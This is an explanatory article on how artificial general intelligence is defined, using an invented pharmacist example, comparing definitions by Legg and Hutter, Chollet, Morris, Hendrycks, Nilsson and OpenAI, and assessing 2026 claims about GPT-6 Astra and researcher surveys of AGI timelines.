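# Definitions of AGI and the distance between large AI progress and AI that does nearly all valuable work cheaply

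## Three kinds of advanced AI and the terms used for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks, rather than only at one, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People who use the term differ on how wide the range must be and how much the system may cost. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered 225,000 dollars in prizes for essays on AI. One of the two questions in its AI Worldviews Contest was how probable it was that AGI would exist by 1 January 2043. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at "roughly human cost or less". It acknowledged in the same footnote that AGI is "notoriously thorny" to define. It said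 its real interest was the threat that advanced AI might pose to human survival, and it welcomed essays that used related concepts.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) applied the contest's definition literally. They argued that it requires far more than "merely massive progress in AI", and also more than "expensive superhuman AGI" or "cheap but uneven AGI", either of which many people would happily call AGI. They reserved the term "transformative AGI" for what the contest had described. The contest drew 135 submissions, and their essay was not among the six winners Schukraft lists in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Its terms are still useful because "AGI" usually covers all three kinds of system.

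### One pharmacist, three machines

Suppose a hospital pharmacist costs her employer 60 dollars an hour. All figures in this example are invented. She checks prescriptions against each patient's other drugs, calls the ward when a dose looks wrong, mixes infusions that do not come ready-made, and explains new medicines to worried patients.

The first machine does all of this better than any human pharmacist, but it costs 5,000 dollars an hour to run. An eight-hour shift would cost the hospital 40,000 dollars instead of the 480 it pays the pharmacist, so she keeps her job. But if a child arrived with a poisoning that nobody could identify, the hospital would gladly pay about 417 dollars for five minutes of the machine's time. This is expensive superhuman AGI, a scientific triumph that changes rare, high-stakes work but not whom the hospital employs.

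The second machine costs 2 dollars an hour and does 80% of her work, measured in hours. It checks prescriptions, drafts labels and orders stock faster than she can. It cannot mix an infusion, it misjudges patients who nod without understanding, and it occasionally makes a mistake that a trainee would catch. If the hospital paid only for the hours each of them worked, a shift would cost 109 dollars instead of 480, with about 13 dollars going to 6.4 hours of machine work and 96 to 1.6 hours of hers. But the hospital saves this much only if her 1.6 hours come in one block, or if she can cover several wards. If they are spread through the shift a few minutes at a time, it still pays her for all eight hours, plus 13 dollars for the machine.

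Even if the machine did its share instantly and for free, she could handle at most five times as many prescriptions as before, because each one still takes her a fifth of the time it used to. A bottleneck task is work that still needs a person and so limits output however cheap the rest becomes. The machine in this example, which leaves such tasks to people, is cheap but uneven AGI.

The third machine does the pharmacist's whole job, including the physical work, for 20 dollars an hour, so the hospital has no financial reason to hire a pharmacist. This still does not meet the contest's definition, because one occupation is not "nearly all" valuable tasks. The same must hold for the porter, the surgeon, the hospital's lawyer and the electrician who rewires the wards. The definition also requires that AI can be trained "quickly and affordably", which rules out a machine that needs ten years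 and great expense to learn each new occupation.

The first two machines fall short of the third for different reasons. The expensive machine only has to become cheaper, and seven successive halvings would bring its cost from 5,000 dollars to about 39, which is below her wage. The uneven machine would still be unable to do a fifth of the job, however low its price. Real systems can have both problems. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one of the paper's two authors wrote that they expected early AGIs to be both expensive and uneven, as the first versions of any technology are.

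Several people in that discussion doubted that the third kind of AI was the right one to watch. The author had argued that automating half of all work cheaply, or all of it expensively, would probably not make progress many times faster. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which the author said had about 400 employees, those employees could do the work of 800, which would be good but hardly unprecedented. One commenter replied that cheap automation of half of all work would be valuable enough to draw enormous new investment into AI. The commenter also thought that even an AGI that cost as much as a person would be worth several people, since it could work around the clock, pass on what it learned and run in many copies.

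A second critic called the contest's definition "relatively extreme" and thought the gaps mattered less than they seemed. This critic pointed out that machines can do some tasks that people cannot, yet nobody concludes from this that an economy of people must grow slowly, and argued that the total economic effect matters most. A third thought that the ability of AI systems to seize power deserved more attention than their ability to do every job. These critics may well be right about how much the first two machines would change. Their objections concern which milestone matters most, and they don't remove the difference between a machine that does 80% of a job and one that does all of it.

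### Five questions that separate the definitions

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of related concepts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. They attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI's arrival to differing definitions, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

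Short definitions leave a lot unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones then used six rival approaches to the concept to assess one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the approach based purely on performance supported the claim. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows how the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. The definitions differ on five questions: which tasks, compared with which people, how reliably, at what price, and whether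 the system must merely exist or be in wide use.

"Most" and "nearly all" tasks are vague terms until someone chooses a unit. Eighty per cent of a pharmacist's work could mean 80% of the items in her job description, of her hours, or of the value she adds. Approving a chemotherapy dose may take her one minute but be the main reason the hospital employs her. Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, exclude it because they want to measure cognitive ability alone. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Another question is whether a system must handle tasks nobody has listed yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes one scheme in which a general system must be able to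 learn new skills. It also reports a complaint by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scheme sorts systems into only "narrow" and "general"; they propose five levels of generality.

"Human level" is no more precise. The comparison might be with an unskilled person, a typical worker, a well-educated adult or the best specialist in the field, and a machine can match the first years before the last. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. It adds that people are not general either, since they fail at large sums that any calculator gets right. It concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and defines nothing. This is a serious problem for a definition based on tests, because somebody has to choose the people who set the standard. It matters less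 for a definition based on wages, since an employer can compare the machine with whoever would otherwise take the job.

Reliability gets less attention than it should, partly because of how researchers measure AI. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed method of scoring. A pharmacy that fills 300 prescriptions a day with 99% accuracy hands out three wrong ones daily, yet a benchmark score of 99% looks close to perfect. Scores can also mislead in other ways. Sarma and colleagues note that test problems leak into training data, and that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

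An average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails at. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, general-purpose models could excel in complex settings and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Models have advanced since the assessment appeared early in the year, but this pattern is a problem for employers because they would have to supervise such a model constantly, as they would a pharmacist who understood rare drug interactions but could not count tablets.

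The price of AI work has two main parts, training and inference. Training produces a model by having computers work through huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Inference is running the finished model, for example to read a prescription or answer a question. The developer pays for a training run once and for inference at every use, so the full cost of an hour's work depends on how many hours the model works in total. A training run of one billion dollars adds 10 dollars to each hour if the model does 100 million hours of work, and 1,000 dollars if it does one million. Jobs that need robots have the added cost of the robots.

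The human wage that AI is compared against also varies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their threshold for inference cost at $25 per human-equivalent hour. A machine that costs $40 an hour would be cheaper than the pharmacist but miss that threshold, and it would be far too expensive to replace a porter earning $18. Any claim that AI is "cheaper than people" should therefore include the wage used for comparison.

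Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when products and workplaces adopt it and when its effects begin to show in productivity, jobs or national security. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gaps can be much shorter for software because it can spread over the internet. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

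*Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind think real-world use should not be part of the definition, because law, ethics or safety may hold back a capable system. For example, a rule that only a licensed person may dispense medicines would hold back the third machine. Some writers instead prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities, so a system cannot qualify until it is used outside the laboratory.

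The contest's wording falls between the two, since AI that "can" be trained to do the work need not be doing it yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still counted a massive expansion of chip and power production among the necessary steps, and at least one forum commenter objected that this expansion was not necessary.

| Question | Expensive superhuman AGI | Cheap but uneven AGI | Transformative AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
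| Which tasks? | Most or all | Many, with gaps that most jobs cannot do without | Nearly all valuable tasks, physical ones included |
| Compared with whom? | At or above the level of people in the job, up to the best experts | Above experts at some tasks, below trainees at others | The workers an employer would otherwise hire |
| How reliably? | At least as reliably as people | Well at some tasks, unpredictably at others | Well enough to need nobody standing by |
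| At what price? (pharmacist on 60 dollars an hour) | 5,000 dollars an hour | 2 dollars an hour, plus the pharmacist for the rest | 20 dollars an hour |
| Existence or wide use? | One working system is enough | One working system is enough, though the price invites wide use | Contest: quick and affordable training must be possible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: also chips and power on a massive scale |

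### Two terms from forecasting

A median forecast is the middle one when all the forecasts are put in order. If five people guess that a new hospital will open in 2030, 2031, 2033, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2033, but the 2090 guess raises the average to almost 2045. In surveys about AI, each person often gives the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the median is the middle of those years. The median gives little information about how far apart the forecasts were.

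The event must also mean the same thing to everyone. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one author wrote that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser target, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubled world output.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The contest's second question was of this kind: supposing that AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is it that humanity loses control of such a system and suffers an existential catastrophe? Somebody can answer "very likely" and still think that AGI by 2070 is a remote prospect. To find the chance that two events both happen, one multiplies the probability of the first by the conditional probability of the second:

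P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B each have a 50% chance on their own, but B becomes 90% likely once A has happened, the chance of both is 45%, not 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their estimate by multiplying a chain of such conditional probabilities, and much of the criticism in the forum was about whether they had raised the later probabilities enough. For instance, cheap inference and a great expansion of chip production tend to come together.

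## How AGI is defined, and what each definition says of GPT-6 Astra

Open Philanthropy's definition is one of many. Researchers and companies have defined AGI, or something close to it, by what a system can do or learn, by the paid work it could take over, and by how much it changes the world. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI had just released. Neither named a test. GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions and fails others, and for several nobody has enough evidence to tell.

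### What a system can do or learn

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition with no human beings in it. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions and rewards some of them, such as a game or a market. They included every environment that a computer could simulate and gave each agent a score:

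Score = sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, capped at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so every environment counts toward the agent's score, but simple ones count most.

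Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that Legg and Hutter conceded there were practical problems in turning their idea into a usable test. The scale also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter preferred the term "universal intelligence" and thought human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the model.

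François Chollet, who created the ARC series of AI tests, objected in 2019 to treating skill as the measure of intelligence. Fletcher and Khan (2026) explain in *Pathways to AGI* that a developer can produce skill at a task with enough training data, and that the result reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. Chollet's measure was instead "skill-acquisition efficiency". A system scores well if it gains a lot of skill from little built-in knowledge and little experience, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Two trainee pharmacists who pass the same exam would score differently if one had needed six months and the other six years. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, gives the matching standard for AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

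In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. They rate breadth and performance separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than that of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, and "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. A general system earns a level only by reaching it across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals of the time as "emerging AGI" and listed no systems at the higher general levels.

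Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and they score progress towards it as a single percentage. They based the score on a theory that psychologists use to design human intelligence tests, and gave 10 points to each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing long-term memories.

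The total score can hide a gap like that. A system with full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% and still not remember any patient it had seen or any new hospital rule it had been taught. The equal weights are also a choice, and an employer who cared mainly about memory would rank the same systems differently.

### What paid work a system could take over

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that machines should face the tests people face when they apply for jobs. He wrote that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to "perform the tasks for which humans get paid", and that one could measure progress by the share of jobs that machines do acceptably. This includes physical work such as cooking and roofing, because people are paid to do it.

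OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI's definition is stricter than Nilsson's in one way, because "outperform" means more than doing a job acceptably, and looser in another, because "most" allows a system to fail at a large minority of work. The charter does not mention price, so the machine that costs 5,000 dollars an hour and beats the pharmacist at everything would count towards AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the contest's.

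Fletcher and Khan quote Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This leaves out both physical work and economic value, so a system could meet it years before it met OpenAI's definition. Fletcher and Khan regard such definitions as political instruments, since a company that chooses the wording also influences what outsiders measure and which problems it can put off.

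Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer then hires it. Mann would say that transformative AI exists once agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. His definition counts jobs that AI could get but has not yet taken, which the usual sense of "transformative" does not.

### How much a system changes the world

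Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed the usual definition of "transformative AI" in 2016: AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many narrow programs could qualify if their combined effect were large enough.

Some writers measure the change by a threshold for economic growth, commonly 30% a year worldwide. At that rate, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth. There is little room to dispute afterwards whether growth reached the threshold, but it can't be used as a warning, because the growth has to appear in the statistics first.

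A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used a much odder measure of effect, the profit that AI systems could generate. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI existed, so a lot of money depended on a term that neither company could define precisely. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had sent to investors, that the companies had agreed on a definition the previous year. As Willison relates, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about 100 billion dollars. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, summarising the same reporting, adds a second condition, that the system must also outperform people at most economically valuable tasks.

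Profit is a poor gauge of intelligence, since a mediocre chatbot could pass by being popular and a brilliant system could fail because rivals undercut its price. Fletcher and Khan add that nobody had settled what it would mean for an AI to "generate" profit, and that tying money to the threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what the technology can do.

The companies then changed the arrangement twice. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, but OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI existed. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition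 it would apply. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition had not changed, but again did not disclose it.

Two months later the issue largely disappeared. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Willison concluded that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. They are probably right, since nothing in the published terms still depends on AGI, but neither company's announcement mentions AGI, so neither confirms it.

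Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, stressed that this was a claim about history and that OpenAI had not officially declared it had built AGI. Brockman went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

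Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he noted that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which gives him a commercial interest in the claim. R&D World describes an earlier conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman in which Huang also said AGI had been achieved, by the standard that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

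On 10 September the AGI Society, which organizes the main academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the position that no test is generally accepted. For some of the oldest tests, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. Those tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers cannot explain.

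Astra's own results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works through typed commands. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society pointed out that a stronger internal model had produced that proof and that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Achievements by several different systems do not show that any one of them is general.

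### Two scores on the same games

The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished, which it used to measure how fast a machine learns as well as whether it wins.

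Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it keeps from one turn to the next, and this accounted for the difference. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could keep using them.

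Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, compared with a best result of 62.7% under the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at 18,817 dollars against 26,098. OpenAI had noticed the effect weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed.

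Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing two companies' models, but the higher score is arguably better for comparing a machine with a person, because people remember what they did five minutes ago. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage the games under the standard conditions too. The higher score also depends as much on the system built around the model as on the model itself. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so anyone who treats a full score as the arrival of AGI would also have to count Opus 5 with that harness as AGI.

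Astra's speed of learning bears directly on Chollet's definition. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But this count includes only what Astra did inside each game, while Chollet's measure also includes its training, which used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, made a similar objection in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He would expect a truly intelligent machine to have read far less than people have and to learn much better.

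When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI. It repeated the warning after Astra's result, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page as the best model the foundation had tested, and his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

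### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the research and consulting firm Forrester. Marcus had argued before Astra appeared, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world.

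Marcus referred Huang to a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had devised for a bet. Its ten tasks range from following a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any person's.

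The criticism of the ten tasks is reasonable, since hardly any well-educated adult could make a Nobel-calibre discovery. But it doesn't support Huang's position, because he had not named an easier test either.

### How Astra fares under each definition

Astra most clearly meets the definition with the lowest bar, which requires generality but not a high level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, treats these as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task that could be put into words. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had already arrived in this sense, several years before Brockman and Huang made their claims.

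Definitions based on work are harder for Astra to meet. Nilsson's includes all paid physical jobs, and a language model cannot do physical work such as fixing a roof. OpenAI's charter is more open to argument because it says "most" work, but Bauschard found no public evidence that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work. TNW's account of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis is consistent with that finding. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long pieces of knowledge work but lost roughly as many on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic importance. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of 80 points means winning about 61% of the time.

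| Definition | Criterion | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | No pass mark, and no exact score is possible |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Meets it, as earlier language models did |
| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | Matches people in the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapter; untested for most skills |
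| Morris and colleagues | Emerging: unskilled person. Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults | Meets "emerging"; no broad comparison with skilled adults settles "competent" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in ten domains | Launch results do not cover all ten, so they yield no total |
| Nilsson | The jobs for which people get paid | Fails on physical jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
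| Mann | Employers would unknowingly hire it for half of jobs, weighted by pay | Not shown |
| Karnofsky; growth thresholds | A change like the industrial revolution; for example, 30% growth a year | Fails so far |
| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft test | Able to generate about 100 billion dollars in profit | Apparently no longer in force when Astra appeared |

The missing entries matter as much as the failures. To test the "competent" level properly, researchers would have to choose a wide range of tasks, recruit skilled adults for each, and test them and the model under the same conditions. This work is slow and expensive, and a new model may appear before it is finished.

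That happened to Astra within three months. By early December, the blogger thezvi was writing in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model. He thought it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways. If he is right, a model can move up by a definition based on intelligence and down by one based on usefulness.

### From AGI to superintelligence

By November, some people were claiming more than AGI. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Two days later, Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, a hypothetical time when AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and gave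 no specific evidence in the post.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not match what an untrained eight-year-old can do. Musk was judging AI by the hardest thing a machine had done, while LeCun was judging it by ordinary things machines could not do. A machine that proves great theorems but cannot drive has very uneven abilities, which support each man's view only in part.

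VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the Riemann proof as machine-verified and listed several other results from the same ten days. But it argued that the singularity had not come, because researchers still chose the problems, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the answers. This reliance on researchers would also count against calling the systems "highly autonomous", which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

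### The charge that the term is incoherent

Some critics think that nobody should try to settle such disputes, because "AGI" has no definite meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* states this criticism mathematically. It holds that a claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success, and how much computing power, memory and time and which tools the system may use. One can then calculate the system's average success, weighting each task by how often it comes up.

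If the pharmacist's cheap machine checks prescriptions perfectly but cannot mix infusions, it scores 0.8 on a ward where prescriptions make up 80% of the tasks, and the same machine scores 0.4 on a ward where they make up 40%. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the budget also matters a lot, since the model did far better when it could keep more in memory.

The paper also argues that a very small change in the tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, because performance may drop sharply between nearly identical tasks. Its final result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. Testing can still justify relying on a system. Similar theorems rule out a procedure that always tells whether a program will crash, yet engineers test programs and rely on them. Hospitals also employ pharmacists after exams and supervised practice, without proof that they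 will never make a mistake.

The paper's argument works well against a bare announcement that AGI has arrived, but less well against definitions based on wages, which supply most of what the paper finds missing. These definitions cover the tasks employers pay for, in the proportions they pay for them, count a task as successful if the employer accepts the result, and use the wage as the budget. The mix of tasks can still change as machines make some services cheap and people buy more of others, so anyone using such a definition should specify a year.

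Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are bad at. Ordinary computers easily beat even Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk have replied that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, so brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

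They conclude that definitions which cover everything are impossible to satisfy, and that definitions limited to human abilities are inconsistent because human abilities are not general. The second objection is mostly about the name, since "match a well-educated adult in ten domains" is a usable target even if it isn't called general. They anticipate this reply and insist that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. But someone would still have to decide what is important, as with "economically valuable".

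Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, make a more practical objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no threshold of ability brings sudden economic effects, so a declaration of AGI is of little help to businesses and governments in deciding what to do. The OpenAI–Microsoft contract is good evidence for their view. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had strong reason to be precise. They reportedly tried a profit figure, then turned to a panel, and finally published terms that did not depend on AGI.

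Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to complaints about the term AGI that a vague destination was clear enough from far away. In 2007 no machine came close to matching people across a wide range of tasks, so researchers could share the goal without agreeing on its exact boundary. His reply is a good defence of how people used the term then, but it helps much less with Astra, which is close enough for the exact boundary to matter. Agüera y Arcas would put Astra well inside it, while Nilsson's test would leave Astra outside until machines can also cook and mend roofs.

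## Surveys and forecasting questions: how the wording changes the date

The definition of AGI that a forecaster chooses can move the predicted arrival date by decades. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists four rounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey has two questions about when machines will outdo people at everything, one about tasks and the other about occupations, and researchers give very different dates for them.

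### Every task and every occupation

The best-documented round is AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them 50 dollars or a donation to charity. It described the survey vaguely so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to reply. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

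AI Impacts randomly assigned questions to respondents. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group estimated the date of "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Either milestone would therefore be reached once such machines could be built, whether or not employers used them.

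As a group, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

AI Impacts calculated these dates from three points given by each researcher, for instance a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Sarma and colleagues wrongly call the results medians of the researchers' own dates. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95%, 45% and 40%. The average is 60%, so the group's 50% date falls before 2050, even though two of the three researchers' own 50% dates fall after it.

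The 69-year gap is odd because HLMI seems to include FAOL. A pharmacist's job consists of tasks such as checking prescriptions, mixing infusions and coordinating that work. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than she does can also do her whole job better and more cheaply. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and might arrive earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

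The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that did everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations" while machines did the AI research. Probably hardly anyone expects that. The two dates came from separate groups, and a researcher asked for both might well have noticed the long wait between them and changed one.

### Why the two groups disagreed

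Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for a catastrophic war, for example.

This could matter a lot for the later dates. Suppose researchers gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2116 if nothing disrupted science, and a one-in-three chance that science would stop for good before then. Their overall probability would be 75% × 2/3 = 50%, which matches the FAOL forecast.

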